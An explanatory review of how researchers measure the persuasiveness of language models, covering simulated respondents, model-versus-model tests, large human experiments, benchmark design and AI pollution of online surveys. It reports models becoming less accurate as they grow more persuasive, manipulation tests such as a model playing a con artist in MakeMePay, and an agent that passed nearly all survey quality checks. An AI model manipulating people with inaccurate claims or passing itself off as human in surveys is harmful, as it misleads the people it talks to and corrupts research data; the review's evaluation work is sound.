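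On individual answers, the three models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as good as two simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 or less for the regressions. The regressions were fitted to human answers, so they couldn't replace an experiment on a new message. The comparison shows only that the models' treatment effects were inaccurate even though their individual answers were realistic.

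Making the simulated answers more realistic could even make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar respondents had answered, which produced the lowest errors on individual answers for all three models. But it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. One possible reason is that examples of what similar people think don't show what an intervention would change.

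A different prompt told the models to reason through a theory that links people's values and beliefs to their actions. This reduced the errors in the treatment effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but it didn't consistently make individual answers more realistic. A developer who compared the two prompts only on how realistic the individual answers were would probably have chosen the one with larger errors in the treatment effects.

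The models did worst on behaviour. Climate beliefs and environmental action correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more than real people do. That would be a serious problem for predicting results like those of the petition experiments, where the approaches that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures.

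Predicted attitudes did respond to what an intervention argued. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the other way, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. This gives some reason to trust simulations more for attitude change than for behaviour. However, the three models are small and dated, and stronger ones may do better on both.

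### Training on past experiments

Fine-tuning can improve a simulation, as well as prompting. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned models on the individual responses and tested them on experiments left out of the training. On these experiments, the predictions of their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human responses.

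This is a large improvement, but matching the distribution of responses tests realism, and Li and Ji's results show that greater realism doesn't guarantee more accurate treatment effects. Li and Ji put examples in prompts instead of fine-tuning, so their finding may not apply to Socrates. Training on many experiments could also teach a model how responses differ between conditions, which examples of people's ordinary opinions cannot do.

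Researchers could test whether fine-tuning helps with persuasion by holding back several experiments that each compare many messages on one topic, then checking whether the model ranks the messages' effects correctly. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes silicon sampling as too unreliable to replace participants and mainly studies ways to use models' predictions alongside human data.

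### One model persuading another

Simulation can also replace a whole conversation. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (2025), Bozdag and colleagues had one language model try to persuade another, to measure persuasiveness without recruiting people. Dementaviciute and colleagues included an adapted version among the nine tests they compared. The model being tested argues for each of 100 subjective claims over four rounds, and the listening model reports its stance before and after.

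The score divides the change in stance by the largest change possible in that direction:

score = (stance after − stance before) / room left to move

On a scale from 1 to 5, a listener that moves from 2 to 4 gives a score of 0.67, because it moved two of the three points available. A listener that moves from 4 to 5 gives a score of 1, although it moved only half as far. This adjustment avoids penalising a persuader whose listener already mostly agreed, but it makes the score depend on where the listener started as well as how far it moved.

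A larger problem is that the attitude belongs to a model, so the persuader may do well by using arguments that the model tends to accept, whether or not people would. Sycophancy makes this more likely, and models that simulated the readers in Anthropic's data greatly overestimated how much those readers were persuaded. Tests that measure actions instead of opinions have the same weakness. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get another model to donate up to $100, but the donor loses no real money by agreeing.

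Researchers therefore need to check these tests against people, but they have done so for only some of them. The ICML 2026 review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* covers 30 automated methods from 27 papers. Dementaviciute and colleagues' summary of the review says that agreement with people was strong for methods that score arguments but mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. *Persuade Me If You Can* measures a change in belief, so it is in the mixed group. If the people in the checks with strong agreement only rated the arguments, those results support using the methods to measure only perceived persuasiveness.

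The nine tests agreed only weakly, which also makes it hard to treat any one of them as a general measure. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The team used the same listening model and the same judge wherever a test needed one, so different listeners can't explain this. The tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another, and most of them tended to favour more capable models. The manipulation tests didn't agree with those or with each other. Zaman and colleagues had earlier ranked six models in six manipulation settings and found almost no agreement between the rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.055.

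Refusals explain part of the disagreement. If a test counts each refusal as zero, its result combines two different things:

average score = share of tasks attempted × average score on those tasks

If refusals count as zero, a model that attempts 40% of the tasks and scores 0.5 on those averages 0.20. It ranks below a model that attempts every task and scores 0.3, even though it was more persuasive on the tasks it attempted. Five of the seven academic studies behind the tests didn't mention refusals. Counting refusals as zero is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave in use, but a safety team that wants to know how persuasive the model could be if someone got around its refusals should leave them out of the average.

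## Two large experiments that measured persuasion on people

Researchers can have a model talk to real people and measure whether their views change, which requires no judges or simulated audiences. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models this way on 707 British political issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on two American issues and compared them with a campaign advertisement.

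### How the *Science* experiments worked

Each participant received a random policy position, rated their agreement with it on three scales from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again on the same scales. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the two groups, adjusted for initial ratings.

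The team also randomized which model each participant talked to, which of eight persuasion prompts the model followed, whether it had information about the participant, and whether it had extra training in persuasion. This allowed the team to estimate the effect of each factor separately. The published total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, since 42,357 different people took part across three studies.

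Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved participants 3.6 points more. Most LLM judges score only single messages, so they miss a good part of a chatbot's ability to persuade.

### What made models more persuasive

The largest gains came from prompting and from post-training, which is the training a developer adds after a model has learned from its main body of text.

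| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Information prompt instead of a basic one | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's view would change. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that this selection raised the effect of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which is probably the source of the headline figure of 51% for post-training.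 Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

The reward model is a kind of LLM judge trained on measured attitude change instead of ratings. Using it to choose drafts made real conversations more persuasive, which is better evidence than a correlation with human scores. It helped the commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. No untrained judge chose among the same drafts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from training on outcomes.

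Models given the information prompt, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, shifted people's views by 10.6 points. That was 27% more than with the basic prompt, an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing (tying the policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) did worse than the basic prompt.

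Models trained with more computing were more persuasive, but how developers trained them mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. Personalisation never added more than one point, whether the model saw only a participant's stated view or also their age, politics and other details.

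More persuasive conditions usually contained more checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and the persuasive effect was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point larger effect. But the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The team randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so something else about the information prompt could have made it more persuasive.

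### Models as fact-checkers

These experiments measured persuasion on people but used models to measure accuracy. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search, working much as SAFE does, then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

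To test the method, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. Their average accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their counts of claims correlated at 0.87. This good agreement supports using a model for work that would have taken people years.

The 0.84 correlation probably overstates the checker's reliability a little, because the team chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, while most claims in the experiments were fairly accurate. If accuracy varied half as much among ordinary messages, the correlation would be about 0.61, by the formula given earlier for narrower samples. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show whether the checker was equally reliable for other models.

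Random fact-checking errors matter little when a study averages thousands of claims, but errors that are more common in one condition could bias the comparison. A model told to pack in evidence may make more claims that are true but obscure, which checkers with web search sometimes reject. The information prompt would then look less accurate than it was. A second human check, comparing claims from the information prompt with claims from the other prompts, would show how large this bias is.

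### More persuasive, less accurate

Methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Errors by the checker are unlikely to fully explain drops this large.

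| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o against August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with and without the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models with and without fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent information, against the information prompt | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

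Developers therefore can't reliably estimate a model's persuasiveness from its accuracy, or the reverse. The more accurate version of GPT-4o was the less persuasive one. Lower accuracy isn't a reliable sign of persuasiveness either, because fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive.

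The last row of the table suggests that false claims weren't what persuaded people. Across the whole dataset, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the team accounted for the total number of claims. But in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. The two results may be compatible, since Anthropic's prompt may have worked by adding more claims, true or false. The instruction to invent information was also a weak test, because it lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

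*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that support the idea that the number of claims matters more than whether they are true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

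Participants had difficulty spotting falsehoods, which supports the decision in the *Science* experiments to use people to measure persuasion and a model with a search engine to measure accuracy.

### Models against a campaign advertisement

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, run in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, or argued against a $15 federal minimum wage. On immigration, a separate group watched a 43-second advertisement for the same position, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

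Participants answered on a five-point scale, which the team turned into a yes-or-no measure of whether they took the side being argued. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The models' effect was about 50% larger than the advertisement's, but the formats were very different. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer objections, while the advertisement lasted less than a minute. Conversation alone could account for a gap of this size, since in the *Science* experiments a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models argue better than the people who make advertisements. It is still useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money,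 provided that voters would agree to talk to the chatbot.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. This gave the advertisement an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. Reweighting can correct only for differences that both surveys measured.

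### How hard it is to rank models

On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect of the four models:

| Model | Effect on immigration (standard error) | Effect on minimum wage (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.224 (0.014) | 0.159 (0.012) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.209 (0.013) | 0.141 (0.012) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.190 (0.013) | 0.117 (0.011) |
| Grok 4 | 0.188 (0.013) | 0.127 (0.011) |

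A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 differ by 0.034 on immigration. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be:

√(0.014² + 0.013²) ≈ 0.019

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.003 to 0.071, so the experiment couldn't rule out that the two models were equally persuasive.

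The estimates aren't independent, however, because both subtract the same control group's average. If that group were unusually opposed to the policy, both models would look too persuasive by the same amount, and subtracting one effect from the other would cancel the error. The true standard error is therefore smaller than 0.019. With about 1,000 people per model, about 2,000 in the control group and similar variation in each, it would be about 0.016, giving an interval from 0.003 to 0.065. The interval barely excludes zero, and four models give six pairs to compare, so one borderline difference is weak evidence.

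Claude Sonnet 4 also led GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage, by 0.042, which strengthens the case. Leads this large for the same model on both issues are unlikely to be due to chance.

But half of the conversations used a prompt that worked poorly for GPT-4.1. With the plain prompt and both issues combined, the effects were 0.185 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.171 for GPT-4.1, a difference smaller than its standard error. Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the models.

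In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argued against each participant's existing view. Claude again had the largest average effect (0.187), followed by GPT-5 (0.156), Gemini 3 (0.147) and Grok 4 (0.118). Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable. Grok 4 did come last for both sides of both issues, but on the full five-point scale GPT-5 had a larger effect than Claude in two of the four cases.

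The issue and the audience made a bigger difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 31 percentage points more of the people who opposed lower tuition for illegal immigrants, but only 7 points more of those who supported it. Every other model also did better with opponents. Because people's views determined which side the model argued, the experiment can't show whether the models argued one side better or one group was easier to persuade. A benchmark with a single issue could easily give a misleading idea of how persuasive a model is.

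### Does an information-heavy prompt help?

Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt from the *Science* experiments, and it gave no overall advantage. Its effect depended on the model:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 0.148 | 0.156 |
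| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 0.104 | 0.137 |

The evidence is strongest for the harm to GPT. GPT-4.1's drop of 0.044 is more than twice its standard error, and GPT-5's effect fell by almost half. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in the second experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok are much less certain. They were under 0.01 in the first experiment, well within the range of chance, and the estimates in the second varied a lot between issues.

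In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained more from the prompt than the older GPT-4o did, so the prompt doesn't harm OpenAI's models in general. Newer models may follow the instruction differently. Because of a technical problem, the team kept no record of GPT-4.1's conversations, so nobody can check how it responded to the prompt.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from the second experiment for ten strategies and had a research assistant check 100 of them. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. But a model may suggest a petition because the person has already started to agree, so the association doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

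Time may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues moved participants on after 500 seconds, while the average conversation in the *Science* experiments lasted nine minutes. GPT-5 wrote about 1,100 words in a typical conversation, far more than the other models, and a reader with eight minutes might not absorb that much statistical text. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Evidence since then mostly favours the information prompt, at least for attitudes. In the petition experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and found that this prompt changed attitudes more than randomly generated prompts did. That result is an average across models, though, and some of the random prompts may have been poor. A direct test would give GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both of Chen and colleagues' prompts, on many issues and with no time limit. Until someone runs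 that test, a developer who wants to know how persuasive a model can be should try several prompts on it.

### Models against human experts

An advertisement can't respond to its reader, so a fairer comparison lets the human persuader hold a conversation too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly paired participants with a model or a person, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

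| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI, even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written at each point in their own earlier conversations. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the team limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters.

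Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. The limit changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more. An LLM judge that compared one human message with one AI message of the same length could correctly rate them equally persuasive and still fail to predict the result of the conversation.

Pleasing the listener may matter less for persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud about feminism with a model that either argued for one side or stayed neutral. Nearly every conversation contained sycophancy, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds. A judge trained on how much people enjoyed a conversation could therefore learn to reward something other than persuasiveness.

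### How long the effects last

The *Science* experiments and Chen and colleagues' benchmark measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. Only the *Science* experiments included a follow-up, in which 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

The experiments with human experts followed people for longer. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5.

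A model's immediate score is therefore a poor guide to the size of its lasting effect. But people may talk to a chatbot many times, and repeated conversations could renew the effect or add to it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, could help researchers study this.

### Actions, audiences and newer models

Unlike the petition experiments, the two large experiments did not measure behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts did, using real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

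Here the team instructed the model to explain what a donation achieves, because facts about the issue had worked poorly in the petition experiments. The team found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result may not apply to votes, large gifts or medical decisions.

The experiments also don't show whether people who changed their minds ended up with better views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing the changes that models cause with those seen in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their views. A model could score well on persuasion while moving people's views in the opposite direction from careful discussion.

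The *Science* experiments recruited only adults in the UK, and Chen and colleagues tested only two American policies. Participants in both were members of a paid survey panel. People elsewhere may respond differently, and so may people who wouldn't choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so experiments of this kind have not yet measured how persuasive the models of late 2026 are.

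## How to build a human benchmark for persuasion

A human benchmark for persuasion is an experiment that researchers repeat on each new model, with the same issues, questions and control condition. Otherwise, a newer model could score higher only because it argued about an easier issue. Researchers can also include one old model in every round. If the old model's effect changes, the participants have probably changed.

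### What to estimate, and on which issues

Researchers first choose which quantity to estimate. To learn how far a model changes minds, they need its treatment effect, measured against a control group. A campaign that has already decided to print one of two leaflets needs only the difference between their effects, which it can estimate without a control group. That difference is usually small. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign experiments, the average advert for races below the presidency in 2020 shifted vote choice by 1.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the adverts' true effects was 0.5 points.

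The benchmark should also fix the format, the time limit and the prompts, because all of these can change how persuasive a model appears.

A human benchmark for persuasion needs many issues as well as many people. Suppose one model's lead over another varies between issues with a standard deviation of 5 points. With two issues, this variation alone gives the average lead a standard error of 5/√2, or about 3.5 points, however many people take part. With 12 issues, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

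Issues also go out of date. The features that predicted stronger adverts in Hewitt and colleagues' 2018 data did not do so in 2020. Replacing a few issues in each round keeps a benchmark current while leaving enough old ones for comparison.

### Running the experiment

Researchers randomly assign participants to a model or to a control condition. In *DeliberationBench*, the control group chatted with the same models about travel. This was a better control than no conversation because half of the study's topics were about AI, and just using a chatbot might change someone's views about AI.

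When several models share one control group, estimates of their effects are most precise if the control group is about √k times the size of each model's group, where k is the number of models. With four models, the control group should be about twice as large as each model's group.

Participants rate their attitudes before and after the conversation. The first rating makes the estimate of the conversation's effect more precise, but it may encourage people to repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. To reduce this risk, researchers can collect the first rating several days earlier, among questions on other subjects. They can also skip it for a random subset of participants and check whether the effect changes.

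A follow-up should repeat the questions at least a month later, since most of the effect in the longest experiments had faded within months. If 40% of an effect remains, detecting it takes 6.25 times as many participants (1/0.4²). Some people will also drop out, and if more leave one group than another, the groups may no longer be comparable.

Where possible, participants should also have the chance to act, such as by signing a real petition or giving away part of their payment. The petition experiments showed why measuring attitudes can't replace measuring actions.

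The benchmark should report accuracy and persuasion separately, because a combined score could be the same for an honest, unpersuasive model and a dishonest, persuasive one. A model with web search should check the claims, and people should check a sample from every condition.

Participants should consent to talking with an AI and to the researchers storing their messages. Researchers may need to hold back some details until the end, such as which side the model will argue. In the debriefing, they explain the purpose of the study and correct any false claims the model made.

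Correcting falsehoods in an immediate debriefing could undo the effect that researchers want to measure a month later, but waiting would leave people with false beliefs until then. It's safer to correct the falsehoods immediately and accept that the follow-up measures what remains after the correction.

### How many people it takes

The earlier rule of thumb for sample size, 16σ²/δ², is a rounded version of this formula:

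n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is highest, at 0.25, when half the participants say yes.

On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. To detect a difference of that size, an experiment needs:

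2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.034² ≈ 3,390 people per group

Measuring attitudes at baseline reduces the required sample because much of the variation in people's final attitudes was there at the start. If r is the correlation between the baseline and the outcome, adjusting for the baseline in a regression multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, which reduces the sample from 3,390 people to about 1,220.

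Researchers sometimes subtract the first rating from the second instead. If both ratings have the same variance, this multiplies the sample by 2(1 − r), which is never better and can be much worse:

| Correlation of baseline with outcome | People per group, regression | People per group, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,390 | 6,780 |
| 0.5 | 2,540 | 3,390 |
| 0.8 | 1,220 | 1,360 |
| 0.9 | 640 | 680 |

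If the first rating is only weakly correlated with the second, subtracting it adds its random error without removing much other variation. Averaging the answers to several questions about the same issue makes both ratings more reliable, which usually raises the correlation between them.

These figures are for one comparison. Ten models give 45 pairs, and a simple correction for testing all of them raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.26, which slightly more than doubles the required sample. Small differences require much larger samples. Distinguishing between two adverts whose effects differ by half a percentage point would take about 157,000 people per group without a baseline.

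### When to ask people which text they prefer

A developer can show people two texts and ask which is clearer, better written or more convincing to read. These pairwise preferences work well for measuring style, clarity and perceived quality, because these depend on readers' impressions. They are unsuitable for measuring attitude change, because people's ratings only weakly predict which message changes minds.

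Each comparison produces only a winner. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such results into a scale by giving every text a strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose readers prefer leaflet A to leaflet B 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If they prefer B to leaflet C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41. Leaflet A is therefore about 1.50 above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

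This saves a lot of work when there are many texts, but it assumes that one scale describes everyone's preferences. That assumption would be doubtful if readers who compared A and C directly chose A only 55% of the time, perhaps because A beat B on clarity and B beat C on tone.

The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding 10 to every leaflet's strength would not change them. The scale therefore has no zero point that means "changes nobody's mind", and even the strongest leaflet could have no effect on attitudes.

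### Participants who oblige, rush or differ from the public

As in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, some participants will guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to match, which inflates effects more than it distorts comparisons between models. Asking about several issues makes the purpose harder to guess, and asking participants to donate means that pleasing the researchers costs them money. Researchers can also tell a random half of the participants that the research team expects the conversation to be persuasive. If that half reports a larger change in views than the other half, the answers depend partly on what people think the researchers want.

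Careless participants usually have the opposite effect. If a share f of people in every group answer at random:

measured effect = (1 − f) × true effect

If 16% of participants answered at random, a 10-point effect would look like 8.4 points, and detecting it would take about 42% more people. Researchers should use attention checks before random assignment. Excluding people who fail checks after assignment may remove different kinds of people from each group, since a long, dull conversation could make some participants careless.

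Some low-quality survey answers come from professionals. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money, and Facebook posts that sell worker accounts on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, found good data on some platforms but not on others. They recommend recruiting broadly for a first study, then limiting the main study to people who gave high-quality answers in the first.

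That remedy could make a sample less representative, because careful survey-takers may differ from everyone else. A sample can also match the population on some traits and differ on others. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared people from the recruitment platform Prolific with a nationally representative American sample. The Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex, but was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, and expressed less moral concern for AI. Weighting can correct for education and politics, but not for differences that nobody measured.

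An average can also hide disagreement among honest, attentive people. If a leaflet on rent control raises support by 5 points among tenants and lowers it by 5 among landlords, its average effect in an evenly split sample is zero. Researchers should decide in advance which groups to examine and recruit enough people in each. Detecting a difference in effect between two equally sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

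### AI-generated answers

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that AI can get into survey data. A person may use a chatbot to help write answers, or give an AI agent a survey link and let it complete the survey. An agent might also operate its own account on a survey panel without human involvement, which is much harder to arrange.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks, so such checks can't keep a capable agent out. The study doesn't show how many agents take part in real surveys. Rothschild and four colleagues argue that an agent would also have to build a credible account history and get past checks on its device. One of the five works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

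Tests of real panels have mostly found few AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor, whereas chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

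Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. In Prolific's own trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by known agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few cases, it could still miss up to about 3% of similar agents, and possibly many more of a new kind. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used their own detection tests on seven platforms and found that the results varied widely.

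People who use chatbots to write their answers are a more immediate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey on drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Suspected chatbot use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers a chatbot had written. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy and paste for other reasons, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use.

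A persuasion benchmark is especially vulnerable to participants using chatbots because they have to write replies. If someone pastes a chatbot's replies into the conversation, two models are debating each other, and the participant then rates an attitude that the exchange may barely have affected.

Researchers can record keystrokes, with consent, and ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 Prolific participants who were asked this, although use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data. In Xu and Malkin's separate test of browser agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. Asking participants directly whether they are AI is therefore worthwhile, although an operator could instruct an agent to lie.

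Statistical signs of bots are easy to overinterpret. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the researchers suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of the pattern of response times, but they later accepted that this evidence was insufficient.

### The alternative annotator test

Given the cost of good human data, a developer will want to know when a judge can replace some of the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts:

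1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, check whether the judge or the missing annotator is closer to the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
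5. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Suppose the missing annotator gives a speech 7 for persuasiveness, the other two give it 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. The judge's score is closer to the other two scores than the missing annotator's is, so the judge wins on that speech. The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, who cost more to replace.

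Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on each of nine datasets with some form of prompting, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same texts, which rarely happens in persuasion studies. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human ratings per text, replace one with the judge's rating, and calculate how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

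They tried this on the data from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion experiment. Agreement among people was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha. A judge could therefore lower it only to about 0.24:

0.31 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.24

Agreement fell to between 0.01 and 0.18 when a model replaced one person. All 11 models failed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.06) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.15). These are much newer than the models Anthropic could have used in 2024, so its automatic version didn't fail only because the models were old.

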